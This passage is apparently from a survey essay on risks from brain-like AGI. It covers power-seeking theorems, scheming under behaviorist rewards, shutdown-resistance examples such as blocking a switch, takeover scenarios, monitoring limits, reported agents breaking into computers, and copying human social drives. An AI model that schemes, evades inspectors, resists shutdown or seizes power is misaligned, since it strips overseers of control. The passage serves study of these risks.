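The argument depends on a symmetry between the states. If a reward function makes Off the best state, swapping the rewards of Off and A gives one that makes A the best, and the same works for B and C. So for every reward function that favours shutdown, three others favour staying on. Turner and his co-authors prove a general version of this for environments with suitable symmetries, which include many where people can shut the agent down.

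Shutdown matters in the proof because it is a state that leads only to itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that an agent entering such a state gives up all its later options. The paper also quotes a stronger claim, which Turner and his co-authors offer only as a conjecture, that optimal agents who care about the distant future tend to gather resources, leaving less for everyone else.

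The theorem is about most reward functions, but engineers do not pick reward functions at random. If they reward a machine thousands of times for accepting shutdown, nothing about that machine can be inferred from the 75 per cent figure. The theorem also assumes an optimal policy, which trained systems seldom find. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two attempts to address these problems. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to agents that need not be optimal, provided that a change of goal can redirect them. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered all the goals that would have earned an agent the same rewards in training. They argued that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result is closer to real training, but it still depends on which of those goals the learning method tends to produce.

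### Whether random goals lead to power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires and uses decision theory to work out which choices she would tend to make. She tends to favour choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve her desires. Gallow concludes that such tendencies only weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. They can also conflict, and in reply to critics Gallow says he has no idea which would have more influence on a particular decision.

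His critics point out that he treats Sia's satisfaction with one possible world as independent of her satisfaction with any other. Real goals are rarely like that. A machine that values a world with a million solar cells will probably also value a world with a million and one. Another objection is that comparing plans two at a time can hide a general pattern. Suppose an agent has 100 possible plans, each equally likely to be the best, and 99 of them begin with raising money. In any pair, each plan is equally likely to beat the other, but there is a 99 per cent chance that the best plan overall begins with raising money.

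Gallow answers that he used standard decision theory and that anyone who objects to his way of choosing random desires should suggest a better one. For a brain-like AGI, it may be easier to skip the random desires and look at the reward functions people are likely to write. Byrnes's example was a bank balance. A machine that wanted to increase it would benefit from more computers and could earn nothing while switched off. This is clear without a theorem, but it is harder to tell how far the machine would go.

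*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, disputes one item on Bostrom's list by arguing that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. This may be right about rationality, but it gives little reassurance about a machine that, like Häggström's paperclip maximizer, judges any new goal by its current one.

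### Learning not to get caught

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on a machine's visible actions and the state of the world. The approval button and the test bench in the solar-cell example both fit this definition, as do almost all the reward functions in the research literature. He argues that training a brain-like AGI with such rewards will eventually produce a machine that schemes, meaning that it pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do something terrible.

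His reason is that designers can punish only the lies and thefts they detect. Suppose that a machine does 100 tasks. Cheating on a task earns 1 extra point if nobody notices, but it costs 10 points if an inspector does. Inspectors check 90 of the tasks, and the machine has learned to recognize 4 of the 10 that they never check. Compared with complete honesty, it gains or loses:

- by cheating on every task: 10 × 1 − 90 × 10 = −890 points
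- by cheating only on the 4 tasks it recognizes: 4 × 1 = +4 points

More inspections would reduce the gain from selective cheating, but would eliminate it only if the machine could no longer recognize any unchecked task. Complete honesty is a simpler rule, but Byrnes does not expect simplicity to make the machine honest, because learning programs already handle exceptions. For example, a program can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

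Designers could give the machine what looks like a safe chance to cheat, then punish it if it cheats. Byrnes recommends such traps as a check, but he doubts that they would change what the machine wants. He compares the machine to a prisoner who has been harshly punished for each of several escape attempts. If the guards died in a riot and a bus was waiting outside, the prisoner would still get on it, because the punishments had taught him which escapes fail without making him want to stay.

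AI assistants could also help people monitor the machine. Paul Christiano has suggested that the reward function should get smarter alongside the machine during training. Byrnes grants that this might limit how far the machine progresses from small evasions to large ones. But he thinks the assistants would miss some misbehaviour and the machine would still learn to avoid detection.

Another proposal is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. People reward the machine for each short step they approve of, and never for the long-term results. It would then have little reason to prepare for a theft next year. Byrnes objects mainly because he expects this method to make the machine much less capable. That is a serious commercial drawback, but it does not show that the method would be unsafe.

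Byrnes admits that his argument is not conclusive, because reinforcement learning does not always find the strategy with the highest reward. Cheating on unchecked tasks is also very different from trying to take over the world. He connects the two through instrumental convergence. A copy of the machine outside the laboratory could earn money and buy computing power, which would help the original with almost anything it wanted. This step is convincing only if the machine plans far ahead and cares about distant results, because a machine that wanted nothing beyond today's score would have much less use for such a copy.

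### People as a means

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that a brain-like AGI without human social drives would see people as a resource to manipulate and exploit, as it would any other complicated mechanism. Understanding people would not prevent this. Hunters think about what an animal wants, and soldiers about what an enemy believes, so that they can kill more easily.

A long record of cooperation would not guarantee that the machine would keep cooperating. Suppose that helping people serves the machine's own goals in 95 per cent of situations. Some writers expect it to develop a general habit of helping that carries over to the other 5 per cent. Byrnes thinks this intuition comes from human beings, who mostly want to fit in and follow norms for their own sake. He expects a machine without this motive to check whether helping still serves its goals. But checking takes time, so the habit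 could survive in the remaining cases if the stakes were low, though a very capable machine would have most reason to check when they were high.

Byrnes does not apply the whole argument to current LLMs, but he thinks it could apply to LLMs trained with more reinforcement learning. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had broken into other organizations' computers during security tests. These incidents show that agents trained partly by reinforcement learning can go well beyond the limits people set for a task. They do not show that a brain-like machine would want lasting power, because these agents also learned from human text.

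### Preferences about outcomes and about conduct

Instrumental convergence applies most strongly to a machine that judges a plan only by the state of the world long after the plan is finished. People also care about what happens along the way. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes gives the example of a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap his onion pizza for a pineapple one, pays another cent to swap that for a mushroom one, and then keeps paying to switch between pineapple and mushroom. He is wasting his money if he cares only about which pizza he ends up with, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth.

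This matters for corrigibility, which means that a machine lets people switch it off or change its goals without resisting or manipulating them. Byrnes sketches a corrigible paperclip maker that gives each plan one score for how many paperclips it would eventually produce and another for how well it fits the idea that people remain in control. The word "remain" matters because a machine with the goal of people being in control eventually might lock them up, take power and hand it over much later.

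Suppose seizing every factory scores 10 for paperclips and 0 for control, while an honest business plan scores 7 and 9. If the machine adds the scores, the business plan wins 16 to 10. But if the paperclip score has no limit and the seizure scores 1,000, the seizure wins. A mixture of preferences is therefore safe only if the balance holds for extreme plans as well as ordinary ones.

Byrnes thinks a machine with a good balance would try to keep it. If it considered rewriting itself to care only about paperclips, it would reject the plan because the plan would score badly for human control. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 2*, one critic doubts that preferences about conduct would last. A machine with a rule against committing murder itself might build a successor without that rule. He compares such a preference to disgust at picking up insects. People who feel it will happily let someone else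 pick up the insects, and might choose to lose the feeling if it interfered with something important. A machine that wants more people to be alive, by contrast, has a reason to build successors that want the same thing.

Byrnes replies that a machine can want people to remain in control no matter who is acting, and would therefore want its successors to respect this too. He adds that someone who builds a robot to murder a friend is still a bad friend. But he is unsure whether this sense of responsibility would survive close examination by a superintelligence.

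Critics of the original post also object that a machine that prefers histories in which it turns off whenever someone presses the switch can satisfy that preference by making sure nobody presses it. People want the switch to work if they decide to use it, which is harder to write as a score for what actually happens. In the discussion of *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, one commenter calls the distinction between the two kinds of preference broken. Byrnes maintains that a partly outcome-driven machine could be nearly as powerful as a purely outcome-driven one and just as stable.

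People are some evidence for Byrnes's view, since many carry out ambitious projects while keeping their promises. But people cannot easily rewrite their own motives, and Byrnes says he has not solved the problem of teaching a machine what "remain in control" means in unfamiliar situations. He also takes seriously the argument that training would push a machine to pursue only reward, at least if its rewards were behaviorist.

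Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training an agent to have preferences only between histories in which it is shut down at the same time. It could prefer making 30 paperclips before a shutdown tomorrow to making 10, but it would have no preference between a shutdown today and one tomorrow. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent would ignore the probability of each shutdown date when choosing what to do.

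Suppose that a machine will make 10 paperclips if people shut it down today and 30 if they do so tomorrow, and that each is equally likely. It can use up the material for one paperclip to block the switch until tomorrow. An ordinary maximizer compares

- leaving the switch alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 paperclips
- blocking the switch: 30 − 1 = 29 paperclips

and blocks it. Thornley's agent compares the results for each shutdown date separately. Blocking the switch would leave it with 9 paperclips instead of 10 if the shutdown came today, and 29 instead of 30 if it came tomorrow. Since blocking makes things worse in both cases, it leaves the switch alone. The proof shows what an agent with these preferences would do, but developers would still have to get them into a brain-like AGI. If they used behaviorist rewards, they might have trouble telling real indifference from an act.

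### A tool that does as told

A brain-like AGI could remain a tool if its owners gave it only limited jobs and it had no lasting goals beyond them. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses the engineer Eric Drexler's model, in which superintelligence consists of many separate services instead of one agent. One service might design a drug, and another might check it for side effects. People would choose the larger goals and keep running the industry the services depend on.

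A future in which the machines remain tools requires nearly everyone to be satisfied with limited services. A company that wants a machine to found and run other companies has a reason to build one that pursues long-term results by itself. If the algorithm is public and runs on cheap hardware, a few such companies could end the tool future for everyone. That future is more likely to last if the machines are expensive and few groups can run them.

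### An agent that gains power unopposed

An AI has a decisive strategic advantage if it could defeat or take over all its competitors whenever it chose to. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that it would be hard to prevent an AI from gaining this advantage. He uses the term "free energy" for opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet taken or closed off, such as poorly protected computers, profitable businesses that nobody has started, and people who are easy to manipulate. The amount of free energy depends on who is looking for it, so a world that offers nothing more to an average person could offer a great deal to a superintelligence.

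Ordinary AGIs might use up much of this free energy before a superintelligence arrived. Byrnes replies that a superintelligence could then outbid or defeat the ordinary AGIs. He expects that if progress came in three or five steps instead of one, at least one step would be large enough for the newest machine to overpower everything before it. He also thinks an early lead would grow, because a machine that gained chips would become better at gaining more.

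This argument depends heavily on his forecast of a very short takeoff. In a takeoff of several years, developers could copy one another's methods and secure their computers between steps, so the newest machine might have only a small lead. Even in a short takeoff, a machine with a decisive advantage need not use it to harm anyone. It could protect the world's computers from other dangerous machines and then delete itself, or hand its power to people. But everyone's safety would depend on that one machine's goals.

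A machine that wanted to survive would also have to consider whether it could do without people, who run the power stations, repair the cables and make the chips. Killing everyone while it still needed them would also destroy the machine. It could wait, gaining influence over a few decades while people built robots and chip factories. Byrnes thinks it could survive without people after very little preparation, because he expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AGIs at human speed.

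That number depends on his low estimate of the hardware each mind needs. If each needed a thousand times as much, the same chips would run only hundreds of thousands. Even hundreds of millions of minds would need machines that could mine copper or replace a broken transformer. Byrnes argues that remote-controlled robots are already capable and cheap, but that few exist because there is very little demand for them. The machine is therefore more likely to gain power while people still do most of the physical work than to cause their rapid extinction. People would then be safe only as long as they were useful to the machine or could still stop it.

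### Many competing machines

If several developers reached AGI at about the same time, perhaps no machine would become strong enough to defeat the others. This is more likely if progress is gradual, as supporters of a slow takeoff expect, and if brain-like programs need large data centres at first. The machines could then have different goals and limit one another's power, as countries do.

Such a balance would protect people only if some of the machines cared about them or needed them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a country can seek power without trying to destroy all its rivals, partly because it may care at least a little about people elsewhere. They suggest that AIs might similarly want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that every desire for power is unlimited. But countries also avoid war because of what they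 would lose, and a much stronger machine might lose little by fighting people.

Competition could also favor machines that care only about results, because they can use methods that more considerate rivals reject. Byrnes does not think competition would make every powerful machine this way, mainly because he expects one machine to win before competition has lasted long enough to have that effect. If the win takes longer than he expects, the danger increases. He also mentions the physicist Michael Nielsen's worry that, in a world of many AIs, nobody may be able to coordinate well enough to control destructive technologies.

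### Harmless or odd interests

A machine might also want something that requires little from the rest of the world. One that enjoyed studying patterns in prime numbers could be content with a few computers and steady electricity. If it depended on people for both, it would have a reason to keep those people safe and friendly.

An odd goal is harmless only if more resources would do little to advance it. A machine whose goal is to find as many patterns as possible could always use another computer. One whose goal is to find a single pattern could stop when it succeeded, unless it also aimed to become ever more certain of its answer. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. It is unclear whether the machine would have enough reason to seize a second data centre if that raised its chance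 of finding the pattern from 99.9 to 99.91 per cent. The answer depends on how the machine weighs a tiny gain against the risks of conflict.

Byrnes is less comfortable with a machine whose only goal is to keep its own reward signal high. Even if the machine had a perfect score in a laboratory, people could still lower the score or switch the machine off. Byrnes suggests that an escaped copy could threaten the staff until they set the reward to its maximum. A machine whose goal extended only to the next hour would have less reason to arrange this, so how far ahead the goal extends matters at least as much as how strange it is.

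### Whether people could stop it

People can switch off a machine if they notice the danger in time and the machine exists only on computers they control. They are more likely to get this chance with a large machine in one data centre than with a small program that runs on gaming processors. But a scheming machine would have a reason to behave well until switching it off no longer worked. Switching it off is most likely to work in a gradual takeoff, because early scheming machines would be less capable and some would probably make mistakes that revealed what they wanted.

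People also may not be able to rely on good machines to stop bad ones. A laboratory that did not know how to build a good brain-like AGI could not build a trustworthy guard either, and weaker machines that people did trust might have trouble supervising stronger ones. Byrnes imagines a machine that has spent six months building a company. A supervisor that checked one decision in a thousand could not judge that decision without learning much of what the machine had learned, so a brief inspection might be almost useless.

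Even a good and capable guard would be at a disadvantage, because it would have to avoid harming people while it fought. Byrnes gives the extreme example of a machine that removes the oxygen from the air to keep its factories from rusting, which a machine that cared about people would never do. The guard could still win if it started earlier and had more computers, so the order in which people build the machines is very important.

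A third objection is that faulty software usually just fails, as when a bad formula in a spreadsheet produces a wrong total. That is generally true of faults that make a program less competent, but developers find and fix those first because they stop the product from working. A machine with the wrong goal could work very well for as long as good work served that goal. Byrnes notes that OpenAI's model o3 told obvious lies, which developers knew how to train away. He worries about lies that nobody notices and that do not reduce a company's profits until the machine has a chance to act on its real goals.

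## Whether human kindness could be copied too

Most people are not waiting for a safe chance to betray their friends. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which the machines described so far lack. Designers might figure out how these drives work and write them into a brain-like AGI's reward function. Or they might emulate a specific person who is kind, and the emulation would have her whole character.

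### Controlled and social-instinct designs

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (revised January 2026), Byrnes compares two ways to make a brain-like AGI safe. Designers of a "controlled" AGI decide what it should try to do, such as inventing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and use rewards and other tools to give it that goal. Designers of a "social-instinct" AGI instead install versions of the innate drives that sometimes lead people to act altruistically, and let the machine form its own goals from experience. These designers trust the machine because they understand where its goals came from.

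Byrnes is more optimistic about social-instinct machines than about controlled AGI, because humans already show that social instincts can produce altruism, while nothing in nature shows that a controlled AGI is possible. But designers who rely on social instincts can't specify exactly what the machine will want. He recommends research on both designs, which people could also combine. A machine that mainly wanted better solar cells might be less dangerous in an unexpected situation if it also cared about people.

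Someone first has to find the drives. Byrnes thinks that people probably have dozens of innate drives, and that the circuits behind the social ones follow fairly simple rules for turning inputs into outputs. In the conclusion to his introductory series, he complains that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards and almost none directly on what it rewards. An experimenter can study learning with just one reliable reward and one reliable punishment, such as cheese and an electric shock.

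### How an innate circuit could respond to a thought

The steering subsystem has no built-in concept of a friend's disappointment. The cortex can represent it, but only as a learned, unlabeled pattern of activity. If Jun says that Xiu finds you attractive, you feel something different than if he says that Fang does, although similar neurons handle both messages. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a way for innate circuits to tell such patterns apart.

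He begins with the fear of spiders. The brainstem has a crude detector for skittering shapes. When it fires, circuits in the striatum and amygdala learn which patterns in the cortex accompany it, including the concept of a spider. After that, the concept alone can cause alarm, so a person feels uneasy when she merely hears that there is a spider behind her, and closing her eyes doesn't help.

The same kind of learning helps to explain how a woman responds to her friend Zoe:

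1. Detectors in the woman's brainstem respond to Zoe's face, voice or walk and switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about a person". After some experience, the thought of Zoe is enough to switch it on.
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal stops the cortex from attending to the woman's own bodily feelings. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is its guess about how Zoe feels.
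3. Another circuit has learned from the woman's own life which patterns go with pleasure and which with displeasure. It now reads the guess about Zoe in the same way.
4. The steering subsystem turns the result into a reward, depending on whether Zoe counts as a friend or an enemy and how important the encounter seems.

A simplified formula for the last step is

reward = F × A × P

where F runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, A is the importance of the encounter, and P is how pleased the other person seems. Suppose that the woman's neighbour and her boss are both mild friends (F = 0.5) and both look pleased (P = 0.6). If A is 1 for the neighbour and 4 for the boss, she gets a reward of 0.3 from the neighbour's pleasure and 1.2 from the boss's. If an enemy with F = −0.5 and A = 1 looks miserable (P = −0.6), she gets 0.3 from his misery.

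Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes people want to be liked. It responds strongly to eye contact, and someone who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the person she is looking at. The woman therefore often gets her reward when Zoe is pleased with her in particular. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person is a friend | The other person is an enemy |
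|---|---|---|
| Not thinking about me | Sympathy: I want her to be happy | Schadenfreude: I want her to suffer |
| Thinking about me | Approval: I want her to think well of me | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

He would give a machine only sympathy and approval. Unlike the approval button and the test bench, these rewards depend partly on what the learner is thinking. A person who gets away with lying to a friend can still feel bad when she imagines how the friend would take it. A machine with such a reward would have a reason to be honest even when nobody was checking, which behaviorist rewards do not provide.

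### How good the evidence is

There is fairly good evidence that people have the motive Byrnes wants to copy. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, the psychologist Batson (2009) defends the hypothesis that concern for someone in need makes people want that person to fare well as an end in itself. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1981, volunteers watched a woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks. Most of those the researchers had led to feel similar to her offered to take the remaining shocks themselves, even when they were free to leave.

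Evidence for the circuit is much weaker. Rats free a trapped companion only if they are friendly towards it, which fits the idea of a friend-or-enemy setting. Byrnes admits that a simpler mechanism could explain this behaviour, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, reports an experiment in which people came to care more about someone whose joy had coincided with their own rewards, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. This fits Byrnes's guess that people who are around when good things happen come to count as friends, but many other theories of learning would predict it too.

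Byrnes does not know where in the hypothalamus or brainstem the main signals are, and he only partly knows what determines who counts as a friend. One reader of *Social drives 1* objected that people can feel real compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. Another argued, in the comments on *Social drives 2*, that the wish for approval can sustain a social norm but can't explain why people began to enforce it. Byrnes replied that norms might start for non-social reasons and people might then come to value them for their own sake. He calls his examples of specific instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". The sketch is still a preprint, and he says that if his neuroscience is wrong, readers should throw out his whole series.

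Beren Millidge thinks that much of this machinery is unnecessary. In his view, empathy arises naturally in any brain that learns to predict its own rewards, so it did not have to evolve for its social benefits. A brain that has learned that a burnt hand is bad applies the lesson to other people's hands. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, as when someone likes feta and dislikes tofu. He argues that a brain would likewise soon learn that other people's burns do not hurt it.

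Psychopathy supports Byrnes's view, since psychopaths have little concern for others but learn well enough. In 2013, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined 48 samples and found almost no relationship between psychopathic traits and intelligence. This is stronger evidence than the couple of sociopaths Byrnes knew.

Psychopathy also suggests how copying the social drives could go wrong. A mistake in the copy might leave the machine just as intelligent, so tests of ability would not reveal it, and tests of kindness might also miss it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others accidentally taught them to fake empathy better. He hopes to understand the 20 per cent of the circuitry that produces 80 per cent of human social behaviour, which he considers more realistic than a perfect copy.

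### What the drives might do in a machine

Copying only one drive could be disastrous, even if the copy were correct. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes predicts that a superintelligence with only the sympathy reward would try to maximize pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. Most people would hate the idea of such a future, but the machine's reward would depend only on how they felt once they were in it. Byrnes wants the approval reward to counteract this. In humans, it leads to pride, respect for other people's wishes and a desire to follow norms.

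Sympathy also gives people a reason to look away. Someone who finds a friend's suffering unpleasant can relieve the feeling by helping the friend, by thinking about something else, or by deciding that the friend is to blame. Byrnes thinks people often help because they like to see themselves as compassionate. A machine that could edit its own code could also relieve the unpleasant feeling by deleting the circuit that produced it.

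The machine would also need to care about the right things. Fiske (2009) says in *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization* that people must recognize another mind before they can empathize with it, and that they sometimes fail to recognize one in other human beings. Byrnes worries that a machine could sympathize with objects or fail to sympathize with people. For example, a machine with copied detectors for faces and voices might feel sympathy for a talking doll and none for a million people who appeared to it only as rows in a database.

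He thinks programmers could turn down schadenfreude and turn up compassion, because he believes different circuits produce them, but he expects side effects and calls the situation "a bit of a mess". Commercial competition might also push the settings the other way.

### Power without equals

Someone who is kind among friends and colleagues may behave differently when nobody can stop her. In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes writes a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, who each represent part of his thinking.

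Byrnes's pessimist argues that the approval reward produces cooperation only among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could discover, so it would not picture getting caught. If it wanted admiration, it could also brainwash people into admiring it.

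The optimist answers that pride can work without an audience. Some people try to live up to how Jesus or even a cartoon character would see them, without planning to brainwash that figure. He also points to Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore for three decades, who he thinks stayed "pretty sane and humble". Lee is a poor example because he had to win elections, and because his government held one opponent, Chia Thye Poh, without trial for more than twenty years.

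The pessimist replies that people often behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power, so pride may need occasional real experiences of approval and blame. The optimist hopes that this need depends on a setting in the brain that programmers could change, though nobody has found one. The danger may be smaller than history suggests, because people who fought their way to absolute power were probably unusual to begin with. But if a single machine held all the power, even a small chance of corruption would matter a great deal.

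The evidence from evolution is also mixed. Hare (2017) argues in *Survival of the Friendliest* that natural selection favoured prosocial behaviour in humans. Friendliness often benefits people because others can return a favour or refuse to cooperate, but people could do little to reward or punish a superintelligence. However, Narvaez (2014) notes in *Neurobiology and the Development of Human Morality* that Darwin traced the moral sense partly to parental instincts. Most parents are kind to their babies, who cannot retaliate, so human kindness can survive an enormous difference in power. It does not always do so, since many people who adore their children and their dogs give little thought to how farmers treat pigs. For a machine's copied kindness to extend to people, it would have to see them more as parents see their children than as people see pigs.

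### A machine without a childhood

Byrnes and Yudkowsky both argue against some people's suggestion of raising the machine in a loving family. Byrnes points out that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that the stories often end with serious injuries. Yudkowsky argues that kind parents make a child kind because evolution built a brain that responds to them this way. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would still have that goal, even with kind parents.

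If designers had already installed the social drives, a good upbringing might help. David Jilk and colleagues proposed this combination in 2017, and Byrnes thinks it would probably work. But the upbringing could be slow. If a machine learned a thousand times faster than a person, it could get through 20 years of experience in about a week. If it also needed 2,000 hours of live conversation, that would take twelve weeks even if people talked to it day and night, and a rival who skipped the conversations would finish first. To save time, copies could talk to different people at once and merge what they learned, or the machine could learn mainly from videos, with labels marking which characters to admire, but nobody knows whether that would be enough.

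Upbringing may also matter less than it seems. Children often drop their parents' habits once they leave home, and a machine that kept learning would likewise adapt to the real world. Byrnes therefore suggests thinking first about the machine's drives and the world it will live in. Childhood would still matter if the machine rewrote its own motives while it was young, because its desires at that age could become permanent.

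### Copying a whole person

Emulation would avoid many of these problems. Byrnes says that if a machine resembled humans in every respect, people could predict its behaviour by looking at human behaviour. He doesn't expect a social-instinct AGI to resemble humans that closely, because it would have an unusual upbringing and an incomplete set of drives. An exact emulation of the physicist from the earlier example would come much closer, and her colleagues would already know how she had behaved for forty years.

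But the copy might not be exact. If its builders could not measure everything in her brain, they might use machine learning to fill the gaps, training the model until it behaved as she did. The emulation might then match her for half a minute at a time, and her friends could talk to it on its first day and notice nothing wrong. But an inaccurate learning rule could slowly turn it into someone else.

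Running much faster than her friends would make her lonely. At a thousand times their speed, she would wait nearly 17 hours, by her own sense of time, for an answer that took a friend one minute. Other emulations could keep her company at the same speed, but they might all be copies of her. After one calendar year she would have lived for a thousand years, and nobody knows what that does to a human character. Her builders could avoid much of this by running her at normal speed, but they would lose one of the main advantages of an emulation.

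She might also edit herself. She could first remove the boredom that slowed her work, and later some of the guilt. Each change might seem sensible to the person the previous one had produced, even if the original physicist would have refused the whole series. Her builders could keep a backup and require her old friends to approve each edit, but these safeguards would work only as long as she could not get around them.

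The knowledge needed to emulate the physicist could be more dangerous than the emulation itself. Researchers are likely to understand parts of the brain before they can emulate all of it. Someone could then build a machine that uses the cortex's learning rule and is rewarded for a growing bank balance, but lacks everything that made the physicist kind. This risk is one reason people disagree about funding emulation research. Byrnes has the same worry about his own field. For value to safety, he gives research on the social instincts five stars out of five, and research on the details of the brain's learning algorithms minus five. He welcomes maps of the brain's wiring, though, because they might reveal the circuits behind the drives.

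### How human a safe machine has to be

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with present methods would have strange motives, a mix of drives that happened to earn high rewards in training. In their view, the world it wanted most would be worthless to people, and everyone would die because it would be powerful enough to bring that world about.

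Joseph Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic but speaks for himself on this subject, finds it plausible that AI will have alien motives, but he does not think disaster follows. He thinks the argument shows that such a machine would be unfit to rule the universe, but he would not trust a human with that job either. People could instead try to build machines that follow instructions safely and do not resist correction, even if their motives are not human.

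Carlsmith compares machines with alien motives to image classifiers, programs that label pictures. A carefully altered picture of a gorilla can lead a classifier to answer "school bus", a mistake no person would make, yet classifiers work well on most new pictures. Similarly, a machine with alien motives would behave oddly in some situations, but not necessarily in the ones where it could seize power. A person whose idea of honesty differed slightly from the usual one would still refuse to tell most lies. Carlsmith says nobody has shown that small errors in a machine's willingness to accept correction would be as disastrous as small errors in the goals of an all-powerful ruler.

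Carlsmith accepts that designers still have to prevent scheming. He also wants people to test a machine thoroughly at one level of ability before they give it more power. Such testing is feasible in a takeoff of several years, but much harder in the very short one that Byrnes expects. Carlsmith's optimism also comes partly from the human concepts and habits that LLMs pick up from text, so his argument is weaker for a brain-like AGI, which would start without them.

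Byrnes does not want a completely human machine either. He tentatively favours what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would take pride in finding the truth and telling people even when they did not want to hear it, and could then help them decide what to do. Some people become like this because they love a subject so much that knowing about it becomes part of their self-image, and he hopes to reproduce that process. This would require copying less of human nature than a whole emulation would, but it still depends on the approval reward, which he finds especially hard to reason about.

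*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is much more optimistic. It claims that a superintelligence with a brain-like architecture "solves the alignment problem and the control problem by avoiding them entirely", if people build it before other kinds of AGI. The post applies this claim both to emulations and to rougher simulations that copy enough of the brain to act intelligently. If Byrnes is right about the brain, the claim is wrong for the rougher simulations, because they might leave out the social drives. It is more plausible for an emulation, but the machine's safety would still depend on whose brain the builders copied and what happened to that person afterwards.

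## Whether humanity would benefit

Even if the machine's goals were harmless, people might not benefit from it. They could survive but lose their incomes to cheap copies of it, or live comfortably off the work of machines that suffer. Survival depends mostly on the machines' goals and whether they seek power. How people share the gains and what they owe the machines are separate questions that would remain even if premise 6 were false.

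### What people could gain

Faster medical research is one of the most concrete hopes. Even if waiting for experiments limited the speed-up to fivefold, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease might arrive decades sooner. This assumes that the machine's goal is for patients to recover. If its goal were good trial results, it could tamper with the trials, just as the solar-cell machine could turn up the lamp.

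The benefit also depends on the owners letting patients have the treatment. In 1996 new combinations of drugs began to turn HIV into a manageable illness in rich countries, at a cost of more than $10,000 per patient per year. Most infected people in Africa had to wait years longer. Prices fell sharply only after 2001, when the Indian company Cipla offered a version for about $350 a year.

Cheap expert labour would lower the price of anything that consists mostly of thinking, such as legal advice, software or tutoring. Houses would get cheaper more slowly, because they need materials and builders, and land in central London might not get cheaper at all. Customers would see the full savings only if several owners competed, because a company with the only machine could charge almost as much as the human experts it replaced.

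Better knowledge of the brain is the benefit that depends least on what the machine would be like, since researchers would gain much of it before they had built one. According to an Asimov Press essay by Schons, scientists could run some experiments on an emulation before trying them on living brains, which would save resources in fields such as mental health research. They could also test ideas about how the firing of neurons relates to personality and consciousness. Schons first became interested in the subject mainly because he hoped emulations would make AI share human values, but he is now less certain they would, given how fast other AI is developing.

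### Hanson's economy of copied minds

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson, gives the most detailed account of how copied minds might change an economy. An "em" is a brain emulation, usually one that does paid work. Hanson assumes that engineers can copy an em as easily as any other file, and then applies ordinary supply-and-demand analysis.

Suppose a good accountant charges $40 an hour, and running an emulation of her costs $3 an hour in total. The first firm to run a copy can charge $39 and keep $36. Its rivals then run copies too, and each has a reason to add more as long as the price stays above $3, so the price falls to about $3. A human accountant who needs $15 an hour for food and rent can't work for that.

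The copies don't get rich either, because an em that pays for its own hardware earns little more than it needs to keep running. Hanson doesn't think this would make them miserable, since an em need never feel hungry and a virtual mansion costs almost nothing, but he expects ems to work for most of their waking hours. Employers would copy the best worker they could find for each job, so he expects most ems to be copies of perhaps a thousand people or fewer.

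The owners of computers, buildings and power stations would gain enormously. Hanson guesses that the em economy might double about every month. If an investment of $1,000 kept pace with it, after a year it would be worth

$1,000 × 2¹² ≈ $4.1 million.

Humans would own nearly all the capital at the start, so as a group they could become very rich without working. But a person with no savings, no pension and nobody to help them might starve.

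Copying an emulation would be cheap, but running the copies may not be. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an emulation needs at least a petabyte of memory, which would fill the memory of 12,500 H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost $25,000 an hour, so almost any human worker would be cheaper. Hardware costs would have to fall several hundredfold before an emulated accountant could cost less than a human one.

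Hanson's reasoning about wages applies to any worker that people can copy, including a brain-like AGI. If Byrnes is right that one RTX 4090 could run one, the card costs about $1,600 and draws 450 watts. Over three years of constant use, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the cost is

6 cents for the card + 4.5 cents for electricity ≈ 11 cents an hour,

not counting the rest of the PC. An em might at least own what it earned, whereas a brain-like AGI's earnings would presumably go to its owner.

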